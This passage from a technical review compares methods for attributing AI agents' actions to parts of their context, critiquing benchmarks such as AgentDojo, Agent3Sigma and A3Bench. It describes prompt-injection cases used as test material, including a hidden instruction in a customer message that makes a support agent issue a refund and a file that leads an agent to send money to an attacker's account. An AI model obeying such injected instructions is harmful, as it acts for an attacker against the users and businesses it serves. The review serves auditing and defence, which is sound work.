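Shah's point-of-commitment rule identifies the latest step with a statistically clear effect as the cause, so it picks the middle step. When Shah ran the tool on a simulated agent with this structure, it picked that step, and redrawing the next step had no significant effect.

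In less clear-cut cases, the step the rule picks can depend on the number of reruns, unless the investigator also sets a minimum effect size. If the agent had a 2% chance of backing out at the last step, 20 reruns would usually show no effect, and the rule would pick the middle step. With 1,000 reruns, about 20 would end well, the effect would be statistically clear, and the rule would pick the last step.

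Shah's other simulated agent fails only if two steps both go wrong, and its estimated Shapley values were close to the exact ones. The estimates also sum to 0.909, against an exact total of 0.91. This agreement is weaker evidence than the even split between the two steps, because contributions along any order of steps always add up to the total. Both tests show that the estimators recover an answer when the agent has the structure they assume. The tests contain no text, so they can't show whether removing a sentence from a prefix finds the sentence that mattered.

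The tool's basic intervention also tests less than an auditor might expect. In Shah's demonstration, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, makes the refund call and writes a polite confirmation. The tool sensibly identifies the decision as the cause, rather than the call that carried it out. It also displays the decision's context, where a person can spot the instruction. But redrawing the decision doesn't test the instruction's effect, so the investigator has to edit the context to do that.

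### Eight records and five annotators

Qian and colleagues tested their methods on eight records of an agent running on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Three focus on memory and five on tools. They designed seven of the tasks and took one from GAIA, a public benchmark of questions for assistants. They computed the scores with the same model, so the results apply to the model that acted.

In one record, an assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component is an earlier message in which the user ignored its advice, bought an expensive laptop and earned $800 with it. In another, the agent searches for a report, doesn't find it, and writes a training manual that it attributes to "alternative sources". The highest-scoring component is the user's request, which described the report's main findings. That result contradicts the agent's account, and an auditor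 could check it by changing the description and rerunning the agent.

For the numerical test, the five annotators worked independently, and a method succeeded if all five had marked its top-ranked sentence. Drop and hold succeeded in 93.75% of cases (15/16), and leave-one-out and ContextCite in 81.25% each (13/16), so the test probably covered sixteen components, two from each record. If so, drop and hold led by two components. Even if those were the only two on which the methods differed, a fair coin would favor drop and hold on both a quarter of the time.

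Gradient saliency ran out of memory on the long records. On the records it could process, it always put a marked sentence among its top three, but those results aren't comparable with the others, which include the long records.

All of these methods ranked sentences inside components that prefix gain had already selected, so the test doesn't show whether prefix gain selected the right ones. The case descriptions raise some doubt about that. When a fitness coach agent recommends gentle exercise because the user hurt a knee, the top component is the agent's earlier reply rather than the user's message about the injury. When a delivery agent redirects a parcel because of a rainstorm, the top component is its own memory update rather than the user's report of the storm. Both components are reasonable answers to what moved the model most, but a person asked where the decision came from would probably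 point to the user.

### Prefix gain against leave-one-out

Chen and colleagues provide a much larger comparison, with 1,351 records. These come from AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the data that agents read, and from the Stage and Canary parts of a security benchmark called Agent3Sigma. Stage has long conversations, and Canary has real tools and files. A language model drafted the labels. Automatic checks and a model-based reviewer screened them, and people verified them. The paper doesn't report how often the human reviewers agreed or which model supplied the probabilities.

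The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first. The figure in brackets is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score over the records when a record scores 1 if the method ranked the cause first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on.

| Type of action | Records | Prefix gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the user's task | 409 | 0.62 (0.80) | 0.37 (0.65) |
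| Unsafe action | 531 | 0.34 (0.56) | 0.54 (0.70) |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 409 | 0.15 (0.51) | 0.70 (0.79) |
| All | 1,349 | 0.37 (0.62) | 0.54 (0.71) |

Leave-one-out looks better overall, and much better on refusals, but the totals don't show that the results depend on where the labelled cause is. Chen and colleagues also report the results separately for causes immediately before the action and causes further back.

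| Type of action | Position of the labelled cause | Records | Prefix gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's task | Immediately before | 117 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| User's task | Further back | 292 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Unsafe action | Immediately before | 189 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Unsafe action | Further back | 342 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Refusal | Immediately before | 205 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Refusal | Further back | 204 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

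Across the three types of action with causes further back, prefix gain is right in 32% of records and leave-one-out in 30%. Leave-one-out's advantage therefore comes entirely from causes immediately before the action. Always choosing the last component would be right in all 511 records with such causes and wrong in the rest, or 38% overall. That is slightly better than prefix gain's 37%, and it requires no model. The perfect scores in the first row mean little, because usually only a system message and the user's request precede the action in those records.

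The refusal results are the most puzzling. Both methods give the last component effectively the same score, so when the labelled cause comes last, the gap between 0.18 and 0.95 can only come from the scores of the other components. Prefix gain must be scoring some earlier component higher than the labelled cause. Its mean reciprocal rank for these records is 0.55, which implies that the labelled cause usually ranked second. I suspect the first user message often ranks first, because adding it makes almost any reply more likely.

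Leave-one-out has the opposite problem with the user's tasks. After several steps, the agent's own messages and tool calls have usually restated much of the request, which would explain why leave-one-out finds only 12% of the more distant causes.

The results for intermediate steps fit the same explanation, though less closely. Some unsafe actions have a labelled "attack chain", the steps through which the attacker's influence spread, or an "execution chain", the steps by which the agent carried out the harm. Leave-one-out put more of the execution steps in its top three than prefix gain did in all three sets of records, for example 80% against 42% in AgentDojo. Prefix gain did better on attack chains in Stage (47% against 21%) and Canary (63% against 29%), but it found none of the attack steps in AgentDojo, where leave-one-out found 23%. The attack-chain figures come from only 12 records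 in Canary and 30 in AgentDojo, so I wouldn't put much weight on either.

### A3Bench and the auditing question

Different parts of an action may have different causes, which a single label per action ignores. Liu and colleagues built A3Bench, a benchmark in which every item includes a question about the action. Its 1,396 questions are of four kinds: which policy governed the action, where a value in the call came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, and what caused an unsafe action. GPT-4.1 produced the records for 1,141 of the questions, and Qwen3.5-9B produced the rest. Liu and colleagues used 100 of the questions with GPT-4.1 records to choose settings and the other 1,041 for the main evaluation.

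Each question has one labelled source and usually some intermediate steps that carry the information from the source to the action. The record before the action typically has 23 steps. GPT-4.1's internal states and gradients are not available, so all the methods compute their scores with small substitute models.

Their own method presents the substitute with a choice between the recorded action and an alternative that lacks whatever the question is about. For a question about a postcode, the alternative is an action that doesn't commit to that postcode. The output $J$ is the logit of the recorded action minus the logit of the alternative, averaged over both orders of the options. The score of token $i$ is

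$$w_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial J}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_1 \exp\left(\frac{\cos(e_i, \hat q)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values, $\hat q$ is the average embedding of the question's main words, and $\tau$ sets how much similarity to the question matters. The score of a step is the sum of its token scores divided by the square root of its length.

For each method and substitute model, the next table shows how often the labelled source ranked first, that source's mean reciprocal rank, and the mean average precision for the intermediate steps. Mean average precision is higher when the labelled steps are nearer the top of the ranking, and it excludes everything before the labelled source.

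| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix gain | 0.26, 0.44, 0.40 | 0.00, 0.23, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.31, 0.39 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.45, 0.56, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.45, 0.46 | 0.34, 0.46, 0.48 |
| ContextCite | 0.42, 0.54, 0.53 | 0.38, 0.49, 0.52 | 0.37, 0.50, 0.54 |
| Gradient with the question | 0.38, 0.57, 0.68 | 0.57, 0.69, 0.74 | 0.54, 0.67, 0.72 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their method gives consistently stronger rankings with less computation. It has the best reciprocal rank and average precision on every model, but on Qwen its lead in reciprocal rank is less than 0.01, and leave-one-out puts the right source first more often. On Granite, prefix gain ranked the right source first for only about 0.1% of questions but among the top three for 42%, because some other step nearly always ranked first, as in the refusals.

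The larger problem is that the comparison is uneven, because the gradient method uses the question while the other methods explain the action as a whole. If two questions about the same call have different sources, a method that doesn't use the question returns the same ranking for both, so it can't put the right source first each time.

Liu and colleagues tested the gradient method without the question, using the gradient of the ordinary action score. These are this version's reciprocal ranks for the source.

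| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient without the question, summed | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| The same, divided by the square root of length | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| ContextCite | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

With the length adjustment, the plain gradient does better than leave-one-out on Granite and SmolLM3 but much worse on Qwen. Without the adjustment, it also does slightly worse than leave-one-out on SmolLM3, and ContextCite does better than it on all three models. So the claim that gradients find the source better than removing text holds only for some models. The claim about intermediate steps is more robust, since even the plain sum of gradients has a higher average precision than the other methods on every model.

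Another experiment confirms that the question supplies a lot of information. Liu and colleagues took 40 records with at least two questions of different kinds about the same action. The reciprocal rank of the original source was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague question about the action's source, and 0.36 with a question that had a different source. With that last question, the reciprocal rank of its own source was 0.70. The method therefore responds to what the auditor asks, which is an advantage for audits.

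Liu and colleagues didn't run a fairer comparison, in which leave-one-out also uses the question. This version would remove each step in turn and measure the change in $J$ instead of the change in the action score. If it matched the gradient method, the gradient method's advantage would come from the question, and gradients would only reduce the computation.

Liu and colleagues compare a complete system with commercial models that read the whole record and name the source. The system combines the rankings from the three substitutes and uses a fourth small model to choose when they disagree. It finds the source for 64% of the questions, against 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the commercial models tested. It does far better than Sonnet on policies (86% against 54%) and far worse on the origin of values (37% against 68%). When Liu and colleagues drop every question whose label a reviewer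 had doubted, the system's overall lead shrinks to 70% against 68%, and Sonnet is slightly ahead if each kind of question counts equally.

Their results on Who&When, an existing set of failed runs by teams of agents, show that asking a language model for the cause can be less accurate than guessing at random. On the runs by automatically designed teams, three ways of prompting GPT-4o found the decisive step in 14% to 17% of cases, compared with 19% for random guessing and 24% for the gradient method. On the runs by hand-designed teams, the gradient method found it in 16% of cases, the prompts in at most 9%, and guessing in 4%.

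### What the labels measure

GPT-5.6 drafted the labels in A3Bench, and people reviewed them. Two reviewers agreed on 97% of the 109 items that both checked, but across the whole benchmark, at least one reviewer questioned the labeled source in 246 cases (17.6%). Liu and colleagues found that each of these cases had a plausible alternative source and was not a plain mistake. The reviewers settled them by discussion.

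One of the benchmark's published examples shows how much the annotated answer depends on convention. A customer gives an email address, the agent looks it up, and the tool replies that no such user exists. The customer then gives another address, and the agent looks that up. The benchmark labels the first lookup call as the source of the second. I would have chosen the error message or the new address, and someone else might blame the customer for giving the wrong address. A method that ranks any of these first is marked wrong, though all of them are part of the explanation.

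The labels are most convincing for attacks. In another example, a file that the agent reads contains an instruction to send money to a particular account, and the agent does so. The account number appears nowhere else in the record, so it almost certainly came from the file. On questions of this kind, the system finds the source 95% of the time and Sonnet 99%. The simpler methods did worse on Chen and colleagues' unsafe actions from AgentDojo, the source of these records. Leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 60% of cases and prefix gain in 35%. These misses are stronger evidence against the methods than a disagreement over the email lookup would be.

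Even a label that every reader accepts marks the visible basis of an action, and the acting model may have relied on something else. Substitute models widen this gap, because a gradient through Granite shows what Granite is sensitive to and can't show what GPT-4.1 computed. Liu and colleagues could check the substitutes on the records from Qwen3.5-9B, whose weights are public. Two Granite models agreed with the labels better than Qwen3.5-9B itself did, although they were much less likely to choose the same actions. Liu and colleagues take this as support for using substitutes, and it is, if the aim is to find the passages a reader would mark. If the labels recorded what Qwen3.5-9B had relied on, we would expect its own gradients to have an advantage. (Granite's gradients may simply be less noisy, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

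The same ambiguity affects some of the method's apparent errors. In one record, a shop's agent retrieves an old order containing the postcode 77242, uses the address to update another order, and then uses it again to update the customer's account. The label for the postcode in the account update is the retrieved order, where it first appears. The gradient method picks the order update, which contains the same address. Later mentions like this one account for 73% of its complete system's errors on questions about values. The method is wrong about where the postcode entered the record, but the model may well have copied it from the later mention. To find out, we could change the postcode in the retrieved order to 77243, leave the order update as it was, and see which postcode the agent puts in the account update.

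## Tests that compare scores with measured interventions

Changing the postcode in the retrieved order would settle a dispute about one record without asking anyone which answer looks right. Researchers can test whole attribution methods in the same way. They use a method's scores to predict the effect of an intervention, carry it out, and compare the prediction with the measured effect. If a method ranks the memory of praised refunds first, removing that memory should lower the refund's action score more than removing any other span.

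These tests don't need annotators, so there are no labels to disagree about. But the researcher has to choose an intervention, and some interventions closely resemble what one of the competing methods does.

### Four common tests

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses four tests that are common in this literature. Here, $f(x)$ is the action score after the full prefix, $w_i$ is the attribution score of span $i$, $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked spans, and $R$ is a random set of spans.

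| Test | What the researcher computes | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | Average of $f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k)$ as $k$ grows | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness | $f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k)$ for a chosen $k$ | Higher |
| Sufficiency | $f(x) - f(T_k)$, keeping only the top spans | Lower |
| Infidelity | Average of $\big(\sum_{i \in R} w_i - [f(x) - f(x \setminus R)]\big)^2$ | Lower |

In the refund case, suppose the policy and the question always stay in the context, and a method ranks the memory above the tool result. Removing the memory lowers the action score by 2.77, and removing the tool result as well lowers it by 3.69 in total, so the average over the deletion curve is 3.23. The opposite ranking would give an average of 1.99. The memory's comprehensiveness is 2.77. Its sufficiency is 0.29, because the refund still has a probability of 0.60 with the memory but without the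 tool result.

Deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how a method ranks the spans. A method that gave the memory 100 and the tool result 99 would do as well as one that gave them 2.77 and 0.29. A good result therefore justifies acting on the top-ranked spans as a group, for instance by deleting them and expecting the refund to become less likely, but not saying that the memory mattered ten times as much as the tool result.

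Infidelity does test the sizes of the scores. The next table compares leave-one-out and Shapley predictions with the actual drops in the refund's action score.

| Spans removed | Actual drop | Leave-one-out predicts | Shapley values predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2.77 | 2.77 | 3.09 |
| Tool result | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Both | 3.69 | 3.06 | 3.69 |

Leave-one-out has zero error when the researcher removes one span at a time, and Shapley values have zero error when the researcher always removes both. With an equal mix of the three removals (each span alone and both together), the mean squared error is 0.13 for leave-one-out and 0.07 for Shapley values. So low infidelity supports predictions about the kind of removal the researcher sampled, and a different mix of removals can reverse the ranking of two methods.

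Shilpika and colleagues ran all four tests on six small models and seven prompts. To score a prompt token, their own method divides the response's probability given the whole prompt by its probability when that token is unknown, then takes the logarithm. To compute the second probability, they try every entry in the model's vocabulary at that position and weight each one by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. In most cases, their method did better than, or nearly as well as, the five other methods they tested. Seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking, and integrated gradients was not among the five.

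In another experiment, they replaced each prompt token with the most plausible alternatives according to the model, generated new responses, and counted how often the original response came back word for word. It came back less often when the replaced token had a high score. This agrees with the scores, but it would be surprising if it didn't, since the score is itself an average over such replacements.

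In one case from the same study, a small Llama model had given a muddled answer to a question about when the Cassini probe was launched. The word "Passage" introduced the text, and its second half had a negative score, meaning that the muddled answer would on average have been more probable with something else in that position. When Shilpika and colleagues changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model gave a different and clearer answer. These scores describe only the probability of the original answer, so they can't be used to predict what will replace it.

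### Hiding tokens in proportion to their scores

Deleting the top-ranked tokens outright can leave strange text, and it ignores how far apart the scores are. "Soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023, try to address both problems. They rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and treat each one as a probability. To measure sufficiency, they keep each token with a probability equal to its score and set the embeddings of the others to zero. To measure comprehensiveness, they hide each token with that probability instead. (Some versions hide individual numbers within an embedding, not whole tokens.)

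Let $D$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities on the original input and on the altered one, and let $D_0$ be that distance when every embedding is zero. Then

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{hide}}}{D_0}.$$

Higher is better for both, unlike the ordinary sufficiency score.

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) used these measures to compare ten methods on six models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. One task was to complete a fact, such as the sport that LeBron James plays. Another, the long-range task, was to produce a word that depended on an earlier one, such as "Tokyo" after "Japan", with an irrelevant sentence in between. The last task was to continue a Wikipedia passage by ten tokens.

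The table gives the averages over the six models. Each score is the sum of two logarithms, which compare a method's soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness with those of random scores. A score of zero means the method is no better than random. Occlusion is a form of leave-one-out that hides one token at a time. LIME fits a linear model to random removals, as ContextCite does.

| Method | Facts | Long-range task | Wikipedia |
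|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

Results varied a lot between models, which the averages don't show. On the facts, integrated gradients beat occlusion on four of the six models, once by a tiny margin, but scored less than half as high as occlusion on Llama3-8B. On Wikipedia, occlusion scored higher on every model.

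The long-range averages are doubtful. For eight of the ten methods, the results for the two Gemma models are identical to four decimal places, even though the researchers tested one model on 209 examples and the other on 148. This is almost certainly a copying error. Without the two Gemma models, the averages are 2.79 for occlusion, 2.73 for integrated gradients and 0.80 for LIME, so almost all of occlusion's apparent lead over integrated gradients on this task comes from the suspect results. LIME is far behind with or without the Gemma models, but the same may not be true of ContextCite, which removes whole sentences and has far fewer scores to estimate.

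Noiser, the method the paper introduces, has the largest average on every task. It adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time and records how much the predicted word's probability falls. The amount of noise is the same for every token and too small to change the model's prediction. The test also damages embeddings, which may explain part of Noiser's lead.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't use embeddings. They gave a larger Llama model the top-ranked half of the words from each fact prompt and asked it to guess the completion. It guessed correctly from 51% of occlusion's selections, 45% of Noiser's, 39% of LIME's and 20% of those from integrated gradients. They correctly present this as a measure of plausibility, because it shows whether the selected words would let another model reach the answer, and the original model might have relied on something else.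 Still, occlusion's selections were far more informative than those from integrated gradients, although the two methods had almost the same faithfulness score on these prompts.

### The correction for how much text survives

Huang and Chan identified a flaw in the soft tests in 2026. The average of a method's scores determines how many tokens the test keeps. If a method gives every word a middling score, the test keeps about half the text, but if it gives high scores to three words and almost nothing to the rest, the test keeps little more than those three. The output stays closer to the original in the first case simply because more of the text remains.

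Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected fraction $\pi$ of the text:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, four tokens with scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 average 0.28. Taking square roots ($\alpha = \tfrac12$) gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.43 and are in the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

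The next table shows the effect on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Value Zeroing sets a token's representation to zero and measures the change in output, so it is a form of ablation. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. The two sufficiency columns use different scales, so only the order within each column is comparable.

| Method | Words kept by the original test | Original soft sufficiency | Corrected soft sufficiency |
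|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Gradient saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

In the original test, random scores ranked above integrated gradients and every other established method. After the correction, random scores ranked last and Value Zeroing rose from last to second. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used the uncorrected measures, so some of the differences between the methods they compared may also reflect how much text each one kept.

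In the corrected results, averaged over five datasets, integrated gradients has a sufficiency of 0.504 with Llama and 0.458 with Mistral, and Value Zeroing has 0.495 and 0.463. These differences are too small to decide between gradients and ablation. All of these experiments used only 16 steps for integrated gradients, fewer than the minimum of 20 that Sundararajan and colleagues suggested, so more steps might have improved its results.

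Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead with Llama comes from one dataset, BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about short passages. Comprehensiveness scores on BoolQ range from 1.56 to 2.40, while every score on the other four datasets is below 1. The averages with and without BoolQ are as follows.

| Method (Llama) | All five datasets | Without BoolQ |
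|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.550 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.864 | 0.542 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.502 |
| Attention weights | 0.768 | 0.567 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.568 |

If BoolQ is excluded, Value Zeroing and plain attention rank above both gradient-based methods. A score above 1 means that hiding part of the input changed the output more than blanking all of it did. Such a score seems more likely to reflect the model's reaction to damaged text than the importance of the hidden words. Grad-ELLM had another advantage because Huang and Chan chose the number of layers it uses for each model and dataset using the same measures they then reported.

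The most discouraging results come from the comparison with random scores. On Mistral, integrated gradients and random scores have the same average comprehensiveness (0.499), and the best method scores only 0.520. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores do slightly better than integrated gradients (0.377 against 0.366). In the sentiment task that Huang and Chan plot, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test keeps between about 50% and 65% of the words. People usually look at the few highest-ranked words of an explanation, where these tests show little advantage over random scores. Huang and Chan don't know whether the methods misorder the top words or the model needs more context than a few words provide.

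### Does a deletion test favour methods that delete?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues noted that leave-one-out is an oracle for a test that deletes one span. Huang and Chan similarly expect Value Zeroing to be the best possible method, in theory, when the test removes tokens and measures the change in probability. They ran a version that instead counts how often the predicted class changes. With Llama, Value Zeroing came first at 0.286, compared with 0.245 for integrated gradients and 0.231 for random scores. With Mistral, it scored 0.283, lower than attention weights at 0.302.

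They explain that a large change in probability does not necessarily change the predicted class. The guarantee also fails because measuring each token on its own ensures the best choice only for the first removal. A method that ranks two redundant words highly for some other reason can do better once the test has removed both.

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) ran a deletion test and a test with known answers on the same problems. They inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences of arithmetic questions and asked the models to reason step by step to an answer. One of their methods replaces each sentence with end-of-text markers and measures the drop in log-probability. The deletion test replaces sentences with the same markers in order of their scores and computes the area under the curve of the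 output's probability, where a smaller area is better.

The test with known answers measures coverage, the number of real sentences whose share of the total attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. A method does well if it gives little or no attribution to the unrelated sentences and divides it roughly evenly among the real ones.

| Model | Deletion: integrated gradients | Deletion: sentence replacement | Coverage: integrated gradients | Coverage: sentence replacement |
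|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.257 | 0.289 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Llama 8B | 0.429 | 0.285 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 4B | 0.310 | 0.238 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.204 | 0.195 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

On both Qwen models, sentence replacement scores best on the deletion test and integrated gradients scores best on coverage. We would expect this if the deletion test favoured the method that resembles it. On the two Llama models, however, the same method scores best on both tests. Coverage also penalises uneven credit, so sentence replacement might have ranked every real sentence above the unrelated ones and still scored badly. The use of the same marker doesn't fully explain the results either, because Walker and Ewetz also used the marker's embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients.

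Across the three datasets, sentence replacement beat integrated gradients on the deletion test in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. A method that deletes sentences should win this test. That is hardly a problem for an auditor who wants to know what happens when a sentence is removed, because the auditor can delete it and look. The test is more informative about gradient methods, because it shows how much worse an auditor would do by using them to avoid the deletions. It would be circular to use the result as evidence that deletion also reveals the cause in some broader sense. Testing that would need a different intervention, such as replacing the sentence with a neutral one.

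Walker and Ewetz's main finding concerns a weakness that ablation and gradients share on long chains of reasoning. Most methods score each output sentence against the prompt and ignore the influence of the model's own earlier sentences. Suppose 80% of the influence on a final answer comes from an intermediate calculation and 20% from the third sentence of the prompt, and the calculation draws equally on the first two sentences. The usual procedure would credit only the third sentence. Walker and Ewetz multiply the influences along each route and add the products, which gives the three sentences 40%, 40% and 20%.

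This improved the deletion score in all 80 tabulated comparisons for these datasets. On long questions with Qwen 8B, the area fell from 0.305 to 0.230 for sentence replacement and from 0.395 to 0.361 for integrated gradients. The consistency suggests that part of the error in ordinary scores comes from ignoring the model's own text, whichever method produced them. However, the procedure sets negative scores to zero and assumes that influence carries from one step to the next. That assumption fails in Mueller's example of a boulder that makes a hiker duck but makes no difference to his survival.

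### Agreement and validity

Every test so far relies on an altered input, so poor results could mean either that the scores are wrong or that the model behaves oddly on such inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, separates these possibilities by setting two conditions for a faithful attribution. Agreement means that the scores predict the intervention's effect, and validity means that training prepared the model for the intervention. The paper claims that gradients fail agreement and perturbation fails validity.

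Gradient scores don't match the measured effect of an intervention wherever the model's output changes nonlinearly between the real input and the altered one, as in the saturation example. Integrated gradients is a partial exception. The sum of its scores predicts the effect of moving the entire input to the baseline, but a single token's score may still poorly predict the effect of removing that token alone.

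When perturbation removes a single part of the context, its score agrees with the measured effect almost automatically, because the score is that effect. The objection is that an ordinary language model is not trained to treat zeroed embeddings or rows of end-of-text markers as missing information. This may explain the BoolQ scores above 1.

This objection is strong against zeroed embeddings but much weaker against careful edits of text. If we replace the refund agent's memory with an ordinary memory about gift wrapping, the model receives a kind of record it might well have encountered in training or in use. How far perturbation fails validity therefore depends on the replacement. The objection applies strongly to the soft tests, since they scatter zeros throughout the input. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their correction doesn't solve this problem.

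Guide Labs' own solution is to train its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to restore masked tokens. A random fraction of the tokens, from none to all, is masked during training. The paper therefore describes the model's removal baselines as in-distribution by construction, meaning that masked inputs resemble those the model saw in training.

If that is right, a deletion test on such a model would measure the loss of information with much less contamination from strange inputs, and a poor score would count more clearly against the attribution method. However, the standard form of this training hides each token independently, which leaves scattered gaps. An auditor may instead want to mask a whole tool result of several hundred tokens, a pattern that is less common in training. A larger limitation is that an auditor can't add this property to an agent that already runs on an ordinary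 model, so developers would have to choose such a model from the start. Guide Labs reports that its model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

### Gradient estimates against exact patches

Internal states allow a cleaner test because attribution patching is meant to estimate the result of activation patching, which makes the exact patch the right answer by definition. Researchers can estimate the effect of patching each component, patch some or all of them exactly, and compare the estimates with the measured effects. The choice of intervention doesn't favor either method, because both describe the same one.

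Early results were weak. In 2023, a comparison of gradient estimates with exact patches gave an R-squared of 0.27, meaning that the estimates accounted for 27% of the variation in the exact effects. In a straight-line fit, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. Such estimates can still help to draw up a shortlist, but they are too inaccurate to report as effect sizes.

A high R-squared can be misleading too. Suppose that, of ten components, one has an exact effect of 10, another has an effect of 3, and the rest have no effect. If a method estimates every effect correctly except the second, which it puts at zero, R-squared is still about 0.90, although the method has missed the second most important component. For someone trying to find every component that contributed to a refund, such false negatives matter more than the average fit. This is why AtP\* in 2024 concentrated on false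 negatives caused by saturated attention weights and by effects that cancel.

The second-order correction that Zhang and Wang proposed in 2026 deals with curvature more generally, but how well it works depends on the size of the change. If $z$ in the logistic example moves only from 1 to 0, the probability falls from 0.731 to 0.500, a change of −0.231. The gradient estimate is −0.197, which is 15% too small in magnitude. Adding the second-order term of −0.045 gives −0.242, which is 5% too large.

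In this example, the correction is about a quarter of the original estimate. In the saturation example, it was six times the estimate and recovered only a fifth of the true change. The ratio of the correction to the estimate is therefore a useful warning even when the corrected number is still wrong. A small ratio suggests that the estimate is roughly right but doesn't guarantee it, because a curve may be almost straight at the starting point and bend sharply further on. When the ratio is large, it is safest to patch the component exactly.

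Exact patches are practical if the errors are concentrated in a few places, and there is some evidence that they can be. In results from October 2026, four components accounted for 80% of the test error on GPT-2, and a few exact measurements were enough to correct the estimates. If the 80% refers to squared error, replacing those four estimates with exact values would reduce the total squared error to a fifth and the typical error to about 45% of its former size.

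This approach saves compute only if the investigator knows which components to measure. If the same four account for the error on every prompt, the investigator can find them once on a small sample and use estimates that take less compute for everything else. If they change with the prompt, the investigator needs a warning sign, such as Zhang and Wang's ratio, for each new case. The number of components that need checking could also be much larger for an agent, because GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and an agent's prefix may be hundreds of times longer than the short sentences in most patching experiments.

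Even if attribution patching matched exact patches perfectly, it would only be as good as activation patching. If the gift-wrapping prompt is the wrong contrast for the auditor's question, or if a second component can take over when the first one changes, the exact patch would give a misleading zero, and so would an accurate estimate of it.

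## Investigations that change the text and run the model again

To test how a piece of text affects a model's actions, researchers edit the text and have the model continue from the edit many times. For example, if an agent issues a refund in 80 of 100 runs with a memory in its prefix and in 5 of 100 without it, an auditor can use that result without trusting any attribution score. Researchers have edited single sentences of a model's reasoning and whole prompts, often to find out why a model did something alarming.

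### Replacing a sentence of the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, often called a chain of thought, becomes part of the prefix. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence in a chain of thought affects the final answer. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions average 144 sentences.

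A simple measure is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer at once. By this measure, calculations matter most. But a calculation may have been bound to happen once the model had settled on a plan. The plan then gets little credit, because the model can't yet give the right answer when a plan is all it has. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish its reasoning:

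1. Cut the reasoning just before sentence $S$ and let the model write 100 continuations. Each one begins with a new sentence, $T$, in place of $S$.
2. Generate another 100 continuations that start after $S$.
3. From step 1, keep only the continuations in which $T$ differs in meaning from $S$. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if their similarity is below the median for all pairs of sentences in the dataset.
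4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

If $p'(a)$ is the share of answer $a$ among the continuations with a different sentence and $p(a)$ is its share among those with $S$, the importance of $S$ is the KL divergence

$$\sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}.$$

Suppose the refund agent writes "refunds went down well before, so I'll offer one", and 90% of the continuations end in a refund, compared with 40% when the agent writes something else there. The sentence's importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75. This number is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence made a refund more or less likely.

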